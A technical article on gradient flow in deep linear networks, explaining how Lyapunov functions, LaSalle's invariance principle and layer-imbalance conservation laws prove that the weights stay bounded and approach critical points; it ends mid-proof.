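# Gradient flow on deep linear networks: what Lyapunov functions and LaSalle's invariance principle prove about training

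## The network, the loss and the gradient flow

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In the standard design, the network is a sequence of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to every entry of the result. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a single number that measures the mismatch between the network's outputs and the desired outputs on a set of examples. The usual method, gradient descent, computes how the loss changes with each weight and repeatedly moves all the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In practice this often reaches a very low loss. There are few proofs that it must, because the loss of a network with many layers depends on the weights in a complicated way, and gradient descent could stop where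 the loss is still high or never settle.

A deep linear network is a neural network without activation functions, so its output is a product of weight matrices applied to the input. Gradient flow is the differential equation that gradient descent on the weights approaches as the step size goes to zero. These two simplifications let mathematicians study training with the theory of dynamical systems, in particular with Lyapunov functions, which are quantities that never increase as the system evolves. They want to know whether the weights always converge, where they converge, and how much of the answer applies to real training.

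### A product of matrices and its loss

Take an input x with d_x entries and an output with d_y entries. A deep linear network with N weight matrices computes

f(x) = W_N W_{N-1} ... W_1 x.

The matrix W_j has d_j rows and d_{j-1} columns, with d_0 = d_x and d_N = d_y, and d_1 to d_{N-1} are the widths of the hidden layers. The network computes the same function as the single matrix W = W_N ... W_1, called the end-to-end matrix. Depth therefore does not enlarge the set of functions the network can compute, and it can shrink it. *Learning Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Bah, Rauhut and colleagues, 2019) notes that the rank of W (its number of linearly independent rows) cannot exceed the smallest of d_0, ..., d_N.

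Depth adds redundant parameters. In *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Wendin and Altafini (2025) simulate a network with five weight matrices that takes 11 inputs to 4 outputs through hidden layers of width 6. It has 198 weights, but its end-to-end matrix has only 44 entries.

For training, put the m example inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix X and the m targets as the columns of Y. The squared loss is

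L(W_1, ..., W_N) = ||Y - W_N ... W_1 X||^2 / 2,

where ||M||^2 stands for the sum of the squares of all entries of M. As a function of the single matrix W this is a convex quadratic, shaped like a bowl, and minimising it is ordinary least squares. As a function of the separate weight matrices it is not convex, and a sign flip proves it. Take any weights that fit the data better than a network whose output is always zero. Replace W_1 by -W_1 and W_2 by -W_2. The minus signs cancel in the product, so the loss stays the same. Halfway between the two settings W_1 and W_2 are both zero, the network outputs zero, and the loss is ||Y||^2 / 2, higher than at either end. A convex function cannot do that.

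### Why researchers study a network this simple

A deep linear network can only compute what a single matrix could, so researchers study it for how it trains. The model is linear in its inputs but strongly nonlinear in its weights. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found that its loss goes through long plateaus and sudden drops, as the loss of nonlinear networks also does. Like practical networks, it has a non-convex loss, many composed layers and a huge number of weight settings for each function. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, add sharp transitions during learning and a strong dependence on the initial weights to these similarities. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the field should fully study the effects of layered structure before it prioritizes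 activation functions.

These omissions are serious. Wendin and Altafini note that with the common rectified-linear activation functions, which set negative entries to zero, the map that the network computes depends on the state of its hidden nodes, and the training equations lose their compact form. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that nonlinear networks, unlike linear ones, can build later computations on earlier ones and can represent functions that gradient descent provably cannot learn in a reasonable number of steps. The standard example is parity, which is whether the number of ones among some unknown subset of input bits is odd or even. Since practical networks do learn practical tasks, something about those tasks must make them easier than parity. Deep linear networks cannot represent functions this hard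 to learn, so a theorem that they always train well cannot identify what makes practical tasks easier. Such theorems can still establish exactly how a product of weight matrices behaves under training, which is a narrower question.

### The gradient of each layer

Pick one layer j and split the network around it. Let A_j = W_N ... W_{j+1} be the product of the layers above and B_j = W_{j-1} ... W_1 the product of the layers below, with the identity matrix standing in where there are none. Then W = A_j W_j B_j. If W_j changes by a small matrix V, the end-to-end matrix changes by A_j V B_j, and the residual Y - WX changes by -A_j V B_j X. To first order the loss changes by the inner product (the sum of entrywise products) of V with

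-A_j^T (Y - WX) X^T B_j^T,

where the superscript T marks the transpose. That matrix is the gradient of the loss with respect to W_j.

Its middle part, (Y - WX) X^T, is the same for every layer. It correlates the remaining errors with the inputs, and it would be the entire negative gradient if the network consisted of W alone. The other layers multiply it from both sides, so the size of each layer sets how fast the others learn. Nam and colleagues call this the dynamical feedback principle. When all weights are small, every layer has a small gradient and training starts slowly. As the weights grow, the layers speed up each other's learning.

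A critical point is a setting of the weights at which all N gradients are zero. If the middle factor of each gradient is zero, the weights are at a critical point and W solves the least-squares problem. The outer factors can also make the gradients zero when the middle factor is not. For example, if N is at least 2 and every weight is zero, each gradient contains a zero factor, so the weights are at a critical point even when W = 0 does not solve the least-squares problem.

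### From discrete steps to a flow

Collect all the weights into one long vector θ. Gradient descent with step size η repeats the rule

θ_{k+1} = θ_k - η ∇L(θ_k),

where ∇L is the gradient over the full data set. Practical training rarely uses the full data set at every step. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, draws a random batch of examples each time and uses the gradient of the loss averaged over that batch. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, set the two side by side: the batch gradient is unbiased, meaning that its average over random batches equals the true gradient of the average loss, and any single step carries a random error on top.

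To obtain gradient flow from gradient descent, divide the rule by η. The left side becomes (θ_{k+1} - θ_k) / η, a change in weights over a short interval of length η. Let the time be t = kη and let η go to zero. The quotient becomes a derivative:

dθ/dt = -∇L(θ).

The flow is stationary exactly at the critical points of the loss. Gradient descent is Euler's method, the simplest numerical scheme for solving a differential equation, applied to this flow. Elkabetz and Cohen (2021), in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, use this to make the limit precise. From each starting point the flow has exactly one solution, which either exists for all time or runs off to infinity in finite time. For any time up to which the solution exists and any tolerance ε > 0, if both processes start at the same weights, then for all sufficiently small η every step of gradient descent up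 to that time stays within ε of the flow.

How small η has to be depends on the curvature of the loss along the trajectory. Where the loss has negative curvature, neighbouring trajectories can separate exponentially, and in the worst case the permitted step size shrinks exponentially as the time interval grows. The theorem also covers only a finite time interval, whereas convergence concerns the limit as t goes to infinity, so a proof that the flow converges does not by itself show that gradient descent does. Menon (2024), in *The geometry of the deep linear network*, aims to understand the flow first and treats discrete steps and random batches as corrections to it, and most of the theory has followed that order.

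### Reducing the data to singular values

*A Geometric Approach of Gradient Descent Algorithms in Linear Neural Networks* (Chitour, Liao and Couillet, 2018) simplifies the formulas by removing the matrices X and Y with the singular value decomposition. This decomposition writes any matrix as an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) times a diagonal matrix times another orthogonal matrix. The diagonal entries, called singular values, measure how strongly the matrix stretches space in each direction. Multiplying a matrix M by an orthogonal matrix does not change its sum of squares ||M||^2, so we can remove the orthogonal matrices inside the loss.

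Begin with the inputs. Write X = U_X (S_X 0) V_X^T, where S_X is diagonal and positive, and split V_X into its first d_x columns V_1 and the rest, V_2. The loss becomes

||Y V_1 - W U_X S_X||^2 / 2 + ||Y V_2||^2 / 2.

The last term contains no weights. It is the error that no linear map can remove, and one can drop it. Next decompose what is left of the targets, Y V_1 = U_Y Σ V_Y^T, and move the outer factors across. Finally, absorb them into the end layers: rename U_Y^T W_N as W_N and W_1 U_X S_X V_Y as W_1. What remains is

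L = ||Σ - W_N ... W_1||^2 / 2,

where Σ has singular values σ_1, ..., σ_{d_y} on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In this form the gradient flow reads, for each layer,

dW_j/dt = (W_N ... W_{j+1})^T (Σ - W) (W_{j-1} ... W_1)^T.

Wendin and Altafini state the assumptions behind this form as follows.

- There are at least as many examples as input entries, and X and Y have full row rank. The least-squares solution is then unique.
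- The input and every hidden layer are at least as wide as the output, so the product W can equal Σ and the loss can reach zero.
- The σ_i are nonzero and distinct, and no two different subsets of them have the same sum of squares. Almost all data sets satisfy this, and it keeps the different kinds of critical point apart.

The renaming preserves the value of the loss, but it can change the flow. The new first layer contains S_X, which stretches as well as rotates, and gradient descent is sensitive to stretched coordinates. Suppose the data consist of one example with x = 2 and y = 2, and the network has two scalar weights, a in the first layer and b in the second. The renamed first weight is 2a. Under the flow in the original weights, 2a moves four times as fast as in the reduced equation, while b moves at the same speed, so the weights follow a different path. Chitour and colleagues define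 their flow directly in the renamed weights, so it satisfies the reduced equation by definition. Saxe and colleagues assume whitened inputs, XX^T = I, for which S_X is the identity and the two flows agree. For other data the critical points still correspond one to one, because the renaming is invertible, but the trajectories between them differ. Bah and colleagues work with the original weights throughout, so the issue does not arise.

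### Two weights

The smallest deep linear network has one input, one hidden node and one output. It multiplies its input by a number a and then by a number b. With the single singular value set to 1, the loss and the flow are

L(a, b) = (1 - ab)^2 / 2,
da/dt = b(1 - ab), db/dt = a(1 - ab).

Wendin and Altafini analyze this system with a general σ in place of 1. Saxe and colleagues show that the same two equations govern each independent part of a larger two-layer network when training begins from suitable weights.

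The system is small enough to see by hand how gradient descent approaches the flow as the step size shrinks. Starting from a = b = 0.5, the flow brings both weights to about 0.843 at time 1. One gradient descent step of size 1 brings them to 0.875, and ten steps of size 0.1 bring them to 0.849.

Both right-hand sides are zero when a = b = 0 and when ab = 1. At the origin the loss is 1/2. On the curve ab = 1 it is zero, so every point of that curve is a global minimum. The weights (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (1000, 0.001) all produce the same network. Larger networks have the same freedom, because replacing W_1 with P W_1 and W_2 with W_2 P^{-1}, for any invertible matrix P, leaves the product unchanged. In the network with 198 weights, the condition W = Σ imposes 44 equations and leaves a 154-dimensional surface of global minima.

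These continuous families make convergence harder to prove. If critical points were isolated, a bounded trajectory that approached the set of critical points would have to converge to one of them, because it could not keep crossing the gaps between them while staying close to the set. A curve of critical points such as ab = 1 has no gaps, so a trajectory could in principle approach the curve while sliding along it forever, with the loss falling to zero and the weights never converging. A single minimum on the curve also cannot attract all the points around it, because a trajectory that starts at a neighbouring minimum stays there.

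The curve also extends to infinity in both directions, so a low loss doesn't limit the size of the weights. For such reasons, Menon warns against naive use of the standard convergence theorems, including LaSalle's invariance principle. Menon's example is matrix completion, where the data fix only some entries of W and the loss does not grow when the others do. With full-rank inputs and the squared loss, a large W always means a large loss, but the factors of W can still be large when W is not. In the two-weight network, for example, the product ab can equal 1 while a is arbitrarily large.

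## What Lyapunov functions and LaSalle's principle prove

Under gradient flow, the weights of a deep linear network could fail to converge in two ways. They could grow without limit, or they could stay bounded but keep drifting near a set of critical points. The loss is a Lyapunov function for gradient flow because it never increases along the flow. Together with LaSalle's invariance principle, this proves that bounded weights approach the set of critical points, but not that they converge to a single one.

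### The loss as a Lyapunov function

Take a differential equation dx/dt = F(x) whose right-hand side depends on the current state x and not on the time. Such a system is autonomous. Let V be a function of the state with continuous first derivatives. By the chain rule, its value along a trajectory changes at the rate

dV/dt = ∇V(x) · F(x),

and one can compute the right-hand side at any point without solving the equation. V is a Lyapunov function if this rate is never positive. Haraux and Jendoubi (2015), in *The convergence problem for dissipative autonomous systems*, use the name in this broad sense, for any function of the state that never increases along a trajectory. Many textbooks also require V to have a strict minimum at the equilibrium under study. The loss of a deep linear network fails that extra requirement, so the broad definition is the useful one here.

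For gradient flow, F is -∇L. Choosing V = L gives

dL/dt = ∇L · (-∇L) = -||∇L||^2.

The loss falls at a rate equal to the squared norm of the gradient, and it stands still only at critical points. Wendin and Altafini write this rate for a deep linear network as a sum over the layers. In the reduced form with singular values, layer j contributes

-||(W_N ... W_{j+1})^T (Σ - W) (W_{j-1} ... W_1)^T||^2,

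so no layer's movement ever raises the loss.

In the two-weight example, the loss changes at the rate -(a^2 + b^2)(1 - ab)^2. At a = b = 0.5, the loss is 0.281 and falls by 0.281 per unit of time. At a = b = 0.01, the loss is 0.4999 and falls by only about 0.0002 per unit of time.

Integrating the identity from time 0 to time T gives

∫ ||∇L||^2 dt = L(0) - L(T) ≤ L(0),

because the loss is never negative. The initial loss is therefore a budget for the squared gradient over the entire future. Somewhere before time T the squared gradient must be as small as L(0)/T. The budget also limits how far the weights can travel. Their speed is ||∇L||, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the distance covered up to time T by the square root of T·L(0). Starting from a = b = 0.5, the weights cannot have moved more than 5.3 by time 100. This bound is finite for every T, so gradient flow on a non-negative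 loss never runs off to infinity in finite time. It does grow with T, which leaves open whether the weights drift to infinity slowly.

### Why Lyapunov's stability theorem does not apply

Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the general problem of the stability of motion in an 1892 memoir, which appeared in French in 1907 (Loria and Panteley, 2017, *Stability, as told by its developers*). An equilibrium p is stable if trajectories stay as close to p as we like whenever they start close enough. It is asymptotically stable if it is stable and all trajectories that start nearby converge to p. Lyapunov's theorems prove these properties using a function V that is zero at p and positive at every other nearby point. If V never increases along trajectories near p, then p is stable. If V strictly decreases along trajectories at every nearby point except p, then p is asymptotically stable. This is because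 small level surfaces of V enclose p, and trajectories can cross them only inward.

The loss fails both conditions at the global minimum (1, 1) of the two-weight example. It is zero along the whole curve ab = 1, so its small level sets run along both sides of that curve and never close up around (1, 1). Its rate of decrease is also zero along the curve. No other choice of V works, because gradient flow started at a neighbouring minimum stays there and does not converge to (1, 1).

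In larger networks too, no global minimum is isolated, so none is asymptotically stable. Wendin and Altafini conclude that every global minimum is stable, but the falling loss alone does not prove this. The falling loss keeps a trajectory that starts near (1, 1) close to the curve of global minima, without ruling out that it slides far along the curve. Łojasiewicz's theorem, covered later, bounds the sliding.

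One might hope to escape the problem by looking only at the product. Wendin and Altafini treat all weight settings with the same end-to-end matrix as equivalent, and in the resulting space the critical points are isolated. In the two-weight example the product p = ab has a single best value, p = 1. Along the flow,

dp/dt = (a^2 + b^2)(1 - p),

and the factor a^2 + b^2 is not a function of p. The weights (2, 0.25) and (0.707, 0.707) both have product 0.5, yet the product grows at a rate of about 2.03 from the first pair and 0.5 from the second. The product alone does not obey an autonomous differential equation, so Lyapunov's theorem does not apply to it directly either.

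### LaSalle's invariance principle

Half a century passed before Lyapunov's method came into wide use. At an IBM symposium in October 1964, the American mathematician Joseph LaSalle dated its rediscovery in the Soviet Union to a little less than 20 years earlier (*Applications of Liapunov Stability Theory to Control Systems*). Soviet engineers and mathematicians then had a virtual monopoly on the method for more than a decade. In 1952 E. A. Barbashin and N. N. Krasovskii published theorems on the asymptotic and global stability of an equilibrium of an autonomous system. Their result is a special case of what is now called LaSalle's principle. Krasovskii published the general result in a book in 1959, and LaSalle published it independently in 1960, so many authors call it the Krasovskii-LaSalle principle. Panasenko and Tonkov (2009) later extended the 1952 theorems to controlled systems in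 *Extension of E. A. Barbashin's and N. N. Krasovskii's stability theorems*.

LaSalle described the essential idea of the 1960 paper as using a Lyapunov function to locate limit sets. The limit set of a trajectory x(t) consists of every point p that the trajectory comes arbitrarily close to at arbitrarily late times, meaning that x(t_n) → p for some sequence of times t_n → ∞. It is a single point if the trajectory converges, and the whole orbit if the trajectory settles into a periodic orbit. A set is invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it for all time, past and future.

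A mass on a spring with friction shows what invariance contributes. Let x be the position and y the velocity, with dx/dt = y and dy/dt = -x - y. The energy V = (x^2 + y^2)/2 changes at the rate -y^2. This rate is zero whenever the velocity is zero, which happens at the end of each swing as well as at rest, so Lyapunov's theorem on asymptotic stability does not apply with this V. But at the end of a swing the spring immediately pulls the mass back. The only trajectory along which the energy never falls is the one at rest at the origin, so by LaSalle's principle every trajectory converges to the origin.

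Here is the principle in the form that bounded trajectories need. Suppose that

- F is locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any point it changes at most in proportion to the distance moved (this makes solutions unique);
- V has continuous first derivatives and dV/dt ≤ 0 at every state;
- the trajectory x(t) stays in a compact (closed and bounded) set K for all t ≥ 0.

Let E be the set of points of K at which dV/dt = 0, and let M be the largest invariant set inside E. Then the distance from x(t) to M tends to zero as t goes to infinity, which is called set convergence.

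The proof, as Yoshizawa (2026) sets it out in *Information Geometry of Gradient Flows*, is short.

1. The limit set is non-empty and compact. Any sequence of points in K has a convergent subsequence. Apply this to x(1), x(2), x(3) and so on, and the limit of the subsequence is a limit point of the trajectory. The limit set is also closed and lies in K, so it is compact.

2. It is connected. For each time T, take the part of the trajectory after T together with its limit points. This set is compact and in one piece. As T grows these sets shrink, each inside the last, and what they all have in common is the limit set. A nested intersection of compact connected sets is connected.

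3. It is invariant. Let p be the limit of x(t_n), and follow the solution that starts at p for a time s. Solutions depend continuously on their starting points, so this solution arrives at the limit of x(t_n + s). The times t_n + s also go to infinity, so the arrival point is in the limit set as well. Negative s works too, once t_n is large enough.

4. The trajectory approaches it. If it did not, there would be times going to infinity at which x(t) stayed at least some fixed distance away. By compactness those points would accumulate somewhere in K. The accumulation point would belong to the limit set by definition, which is a contradiction.

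5. V is constant on it. Along the trajectory V never increases, and on the compact set K it has a lower bound, so V(x(t)) tends to some number c. If x(t_n) → p, then V(p) = c by continuity. This holds for every p in the limit set.

6. The derivative of V vanishes on it. A solution that starts in the limit set stays there, by step 3, and V equals c there, by step 5. V is therefore constant along this solution, and its rate of change is zero. The limit set is an invariant set inside E, so it lies in M.

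The argument does not require V to be positive or to have an isolated minimum. LaSalle's *An Invariance Principle in the Theory of Stability*, a 1966 technical report, stresses this freedom but also notes that a Lyapunov function can be uninformative. For example, the zero function qualifies, but E is then the whole space and the principle gives no information. The sum of two Lyapunov functions is also a Lyapunov function, and its rate of change is zero only where both of theirs are, so adding functions can only sharpen the result.

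Training can violate two of the hypotheses. The first is boundedness. Take the loss log(1 + e^{-w}) of a single weight w, which is a standard loss for classification. Under gradient flow, w always increases and goes to infinity, while the loss tends to zero. The loss has no critical points, and the limit set is empty. LaSalle covers such cases by adding a point at infinity, so that every solution that remains in the region where V is a Lyapunov function approaches M ∪ {∞}. If M is bounded, the solution must either approach M or go to infinity. The critical points of a deep linear network form an unbounded set, so this either-or conclusion doesn't apply, and boundedness needs a separate proof.

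Step 3 assumes that F does not depend on time. LaSalle showed that the principle can fail without this assumption by letting the friction on the spring grow, as in x'' + (2 + e^t) x' + x = 0. The energy still never increases, but the solution x(t) = 1 + e^{-t} tends to 1 instead of the rest position 0. Gradient flow with a decaying learning rate can fail in the same way. If the right-hand side of the two-weight flow is multiplied by e^{-t}, the weights follow the same path as before, but only as far as the ordinary flow gets by time 1. From a = b = 0.5 they tend to about (0.843, 0.843), where the gradient is not zero.

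### What follows for gradient flow

For gradient flow with V = L, E is the set of points where ||∇L||^2 = 0, that is, the critical points of L in K. Each critical point is an equilibrium, so E is invariant and M = E. Every bounded trajectory therefore approaches the set of critical points, and ∇L tends to zero along it.

LaSalle's refinement from E to M is thus not needed here, and we can prove that the squared gradient tends to zero without using limit sets. Haraux and Jendoubi prove a lemma that a uniformly continuous function with a finite total integral tends to zero. The squared gradient has a finite integral, at most L(0). On a bounded trajectory it also changes at a bounded rate, so it is uniformly continuous. If it kept returning to some value h > 0, each return would add at least a fixed amount to the integral, making the total infinite. Unlike the lemma, the invariance principle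 also implies that the limit set is connected and that the loss is the same at all its points.

In the two-weight example, the weights stay bounded because a^2 - b^2 is constant along the flow, as the next section explains. The gradient therefore tends to zero, and so does the distance from (a, b) to the set of critical points, which consists of the origin and the curve ab = 1.

The limit set of a trajectory is connected, so it cannot contain both the origin and points on the curve, which are separate closed sets. Each trajectory therefore either converges to the origin or approaches the curve. The loss is 1/2 at the origin and never rises along a trajectory, so a trajectory that starts with a loss below 1/2 cannot converge to the origin. This means the loss tends to zero from every start with ab strictly between 0 and 2, including a = b = 0.5.

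In general, the principle does not guarantee convergence to a global minimum. If the flow starts at a = 1, b = -1, where the loss is 2, symmetry keeps the weights on the line b = -a. On this line da/dt = -a(1 + a^2), so the weights converge to the origin, a saddle with loss 1/2. This trajectory satisfies every hypothesis and conclusion of the principle. Determining which starting points lead to such a saddle requires analyzing the critical points themselves, because the loss identity does not distinguish among them.

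LaSalle's principle also does not prove that a trajectory converges to a single point. Yoshizawa gives this caution for gradient flows, because a trajectory could drift forever along a family of critical points. This could happen even if the gradient vanishes over time. If the speed of the weights were 1/(1 + t), the integral of its square would be 1, so the loss would fall by only a finite amount, but the distance travelled would grow like log(1 + t), without bound. Wendin and Altafini note that gradient trajectories cross the level surfaces of the loss at right angles, so they never travel inside one. They could still drift, since the level surfaces close to a curve of minima need not run parallel to it. This cannot happen with a single variable, because bounded solutions are monotonic. Haraux and Jendoubi report that in two variables there are infinitely differentiable functions whose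 gradient flow has bounded trajectories that never converge. Ruling this out for deep linear networks takes Łojasiewicz's theorem, which applies because their loss is a polynomial.

LaSalle's principle also gives no convergence rate. From a = b = 0.001, the two-weight flow takes about 6.9 units of time to reduce the loss from 1/2 to 1/8. From a = b = 0.000001 it takes about 13.8, and this time grows without bound as the starting point approaches the origin. The bound L(0)/T from the integral does not help, because it only limits the smallest gradient so far. At a = b = 0.001 the gradient norm is already only 0.0014, although nearly all the learning is still to come.

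### Proper costs, and what a matrix product does to them

The standard way to check that trajectories are bounded also uses the Lyapunov function. LaSalle showed, as a corollary of the principle, that if the set of states where V is below some level is bounded and V never increases there, then every solution that starts in the set stays in it and approaches M.

De Oliveira, Jatkar and Sontag (2025), in *On the Convergence of Overparameterized Problems*, study costs f(W) of a single matrix that are proper, meaning that the set of matrices with cost in any compact range is compact. For a continuous cost with a lower bound, this is the same as requiring compact sublevel sets {W : f(W) ≤ c}. Under the gradient flow of f, the cost never exceeds its initial value, so W(t) stays in one compact sublevel set. The Krasovskii-LaSalle principle then shows that W(t) approaches the critical points of f,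 without more specific assumptions about f.

The squared loss is proper as a function of W when X has full row rank. If X has lower rank, there is a nonzero matrix V with VX = 0. Adding any multiple of V to W then leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss is not proper even for a single matrix. The classification loss log(1 + e^{-w}) is not proper either.

The cost is never proper once W is replaced by a product of matrices. With two layers, the cost is g(W_1, W_2) = f(W_2 W_1). Multiplying W_1 by a large number and dividing W_2 by it leaves the product unchanged, so the parameters can grow without bound while the cost stays the same, as de Oliveira and colleagues point out. With more layers, the same rescaling works on any two neighbouring matrices.

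The two-weight example shows the difference. The loss (1 - w)^2 / 2 is at most 0.281 when the product w is in the compact interval from 0.25 to 1.75. In terms of the weights a and b, the same condition describes the region between the curves ab = 0.25 and ab = 1.75, which extends to infinity along both axes. When the flow starts at a = b = 0.5, the falling loss keeps the product inside the interval, but it does not by itself keep a and b bounded.

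The product also adds critical points, such as the origin in the two-weight example. Even for a bounded trajectory, LaSalle's principle applied to g shows only that the trajectory approaches the set of critical points of g, and some of these are not critical for f.

De Oliveira and colleagues nevertheless prove that every solution of the flow of g exists for all time and converges to a critical point of g. They assume that f is proper, is real analytic (locally equal to a convergent power series) and attains its minimum in the interior of its domain. Because f is proper, the end-to-end matrix still stays bounded. The imbalance is constant along the flow, so the separate weight matrices stay bounded too.

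## Why the weights stay bounded

Multiplying one weight matrix by 1000 and dividing the next by 1000 leaves the loss unchanged, so a falling loss alone does not guarantee that the weights stay bounded, as LaSalle's principle requires. But gradient flow cannot rescale the weights this way, because it conserves a quantity that the rescaling changes.

### The conservation law

Let R = (Y - WX) X^T be the factor that all the gradients share. With A_j the product of the layers above layer j and B_j the product of the layers below, the flow is

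dW_j/dt = A_j^T R B_j^T.

Multiply both sides on the right by W_j^T. Since W_j B_j = B_{j+1} and A_j = A_{j+1} W_{j+1},

(dW_j/dt) W_j^T = A_j^T R B_{j+1}^T = W_{j+1}^T A_{j+1}^T R B_{j+1}^T = W_{j+1}^T (dW_{j+1}/dt).

Now add to each side its own transpose. By the product rule, the left side becomes the derivative of W_j W_j^T and the right side becomes the derivative of W_{j+1}^T W_{j+1}. The two derivatives are equal, so the matrix

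C_j = W_j W_j^T - W_{j+1}^T W_{j+1}

stays constant along the flow. It is the imbalance between layers j and j+1. Taking its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) shows that ||W_j||^2 - ||W_{j+1}||^2 is constant too.

This derivation works for any R, so it holds for every differentiable loss that depends on the weights only through their product. In *Convergence of Gradient Flow for Learning Convolutional Neural Networks*, Diederen, Rauhut and Terstiege (2026) derive the trace version from the fact that the loss does not change when one layer is multiplied by a factor κ and another is divided by κ. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the direction of this rescaling, so the flow never moves in that direction.

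Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025) report in *Intrinsic Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* that the matrices C_j account for all the conservation laws that come from the product structure, whatever the data. This has been proved for two layers and checked with computer algebra for deeper networks. With ReLU activations, only the diagonal entries of each C_j stay constant.

Weights are balanced when every C_j is zero, and a flow that starts balanced stays balanced. Neighbouring layers then have the same nonzero singular values, and each nonzero singular value of W is the N-th power of a singular value that the layers share. For example, if the largest singular value of a product of three balanced layers is 1000, the largest in each layer is 10. Few starting weights are exactly balanced, but small random weights are close to it. Making the starting weights 100 times smaller makes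 their imbalances 10,000 times smaller, and the imbalances do not grow as the weights grow during training.

With balanced weights, the end-to-end matrix obeys an equation of its own. Bah and colleagues write it as

dW/dt = Σ_j (W W^T)^{(N-j)/N} R (W^T W)^{(j-1)/N},

where j runs from 1 to N. The individual layers have disappeared from the right-hand side.

### Two weights

In the two-weight example the law says that a^2 - b^2 = c for some constant c. Each trajectory stays on one hyperbola, or on one of the lines b = a and b = -a if c = 0. Squaring gives (a^2 + b^2)^2 = (a^2 - b^2)^2 + 4a^2 b^2, and therefore

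a^2 + b^2 = sqrt(c^2 + 4(ab)^2).

The right-hand side depends only on the constant c and the product ab. The loss (1 - ab)^2 / 2 never rises above its initial value L(0), so |ab| is at most 1 + sqrt(2L(0)). Starting from a = b = 0.5, this bound is 1.75, and since c = 0, a^2 + b^2 never exceeds 3.5.

The bound depends on the starting point. The weights (500, 0.0005) have the same product, 0.25, but c is about 250,000. The flow from there ends near (500, 0.002), so the weights stay large but bounded. LaSalle's principle requires a bound only for the trajectory in question, not a single bound for all trajectories.

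The same formula turns the previous section's equation for the product p = ab into

dp/dt = sqrt(c^2 + 4p^2) (1 - p).

Once the starting weights fix c, this is an autonomous equation for p. Marcotte and colleagues derive a similar equation for one hidden node with any number of inputs. With more hidden nodes, the imbalance and the current product do not always determine how the product moves. In certain two-layer configurations, they do so only if the starting weights are what Marcotte and colleagues call relaxed balanced.

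A larger |c| also makes the product move faster. De Oliveira and colleagues prove this for networks with one input, one output and a hidden layer of any width. If two flows start with the same product, the loss of the one with the larger imbalance never exceeds the other's.

For two weights, the law even rules out moving along the curve of global minima, because each hyperbola meets the curve ab = 1 at only two points, one on each branch. In larger networks, if the weights are balanced, replacing W_1 by Q W_1 and W_2 by W_2 Q^T for any orthogonal matrix Q leaves the product unchanged and the weights balanced. A continuous family of minima can therefore share the same imbalance, and the law alone does not rule out moving along it.

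### The proof for any depth

When the layers are matrices, knowing their product and the difference between their squared norms is not enough to bound them. For example, in a network with one input, two hidden nodes and one output, let W_1 be the column (M, 0) and W_2 the row (0, M). The product is 0 and the norms are equal, yet M can be arbitrarily large. The full imbalance matrix does grow with M, because its diagonal entries are M^2 and -M^2. Bah and colleagues use the whole matrix to bound every layer, assuming that XX^T has full rank.

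First, the loss bounds the end-to-end matrix. Write W = (WX) X^T (XX^T)^{-1}. The norm of WX is at most ||WX - Y|| + ||Y||, and ||WX - Y|| is sqrt(2L), which never exceeds its initial value. Hence

||W|| ≤ (sqrt(2L(0)) + ||Y||) ||X^T (XX^T)^{-1}||.

Second, the conservation law turns WW^T into a power of the last layer plus smaller terms. For three layers, replace W_1 W_1^T by W_2^T W_2 + C_1:

WW^T = W_3 W_2 (W_2^T W_2 + C_1) W_2^T W_3^T
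= W_3 (W_2 W_2^T)^2 W_3^T + W_3 W_2 C_1 W_2^T W_3^T.

Then replace W_2 W_2^T by W_3^T W_3 + C_2 in the first term and expand the square. The result is (W_3 W_3^T)^3, which contains six weight factors, plus terms that contain at most four, because every constant matrix takes the place of two weight factors. With N layers, the same substitutions give

WW^T = (W_N W_N^T)^N + P,

where P is a polynomial in the weight matrices of degree at most 2N - 2. For two weights this is simply a^2 b^2 = b^4 + c b^2.

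Third, compare the sizes of the two sides. Let s be the largest singular value of W_N. The norm of (W_N W_N^T)^N is at least s^{2N}. The squared norms of the layers differ only by constants, so the norm of every layer is at most a constant times s plus another constant, and the norm of P is at most a polynomial p(s) of degree 2N - 2. Therefore

s^{2N} ≤ ||W||^2 + p(s).

If s were very large, the left side would exceed the right, because ||W|| is bounded and p has a lower degree. So s is bounded, and so is every layer. The norm of each layer is at most a constant times ||W||^{1/N} plus another constant, where both constants depend only on the layer sizes and the initial weights.

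The square-root bound on the distance travelled already implied that the flow exists for all time, but it grows with time. Because the new bound does not grow, LaSalle's principle applies to every trajectory, and the weights always approach the set of critical points, for any widths and initial weights.

Chitour and colleagues had earlier proved boundedness by another route, and reported finding no argument in the literature that the flow exists for all time. Their proof follows the squared norm of the last layer. In the reduced form with target Σ, it satisfies

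d||W_N||^2/dt = 2 tr((Σ - W) W^T) ≤ 2 ||W|| (||Σ|| - ||W||),

where tr is the trace. The last layer therefore shrinks whenever the end-to-end matrix is larger than the target. By the conservation law, a very large last layer implies a large end-to-end matrix, so the last layer cannot grow beyond a certain size. Bah and colleagues dropped two of the earlier proof's assumptions, that the input and the hidden layers are at least as wide as the output. The second excluded autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input through a narrow hidden layer.

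### Data that do not span the inputs

The first step of the proof inverts XX^T, which is impossible if the examples do not span the input space. Suppose the second input coordinate is zero in every example. The second column of W_1 then has no effect on the loss, so its gradient is zero and it never changes. The second column of W still changes as the layers above W_1 change, and the loss does not bound it.

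The weights are still bounded. Let the columns of a matrix Q form an orthonormal basis of the span of the examples, and split W_1 into the part that acts on this span, W_1 Q, and the part that acts on the perpendicular directions. The gradient with respect to W_1 ends in the factor X^T, so the second part stays constant. The loss depends only on the first part, because

W_N ... W_1 X = W_N ... W_2 (W_1 Q)(Q^T X).

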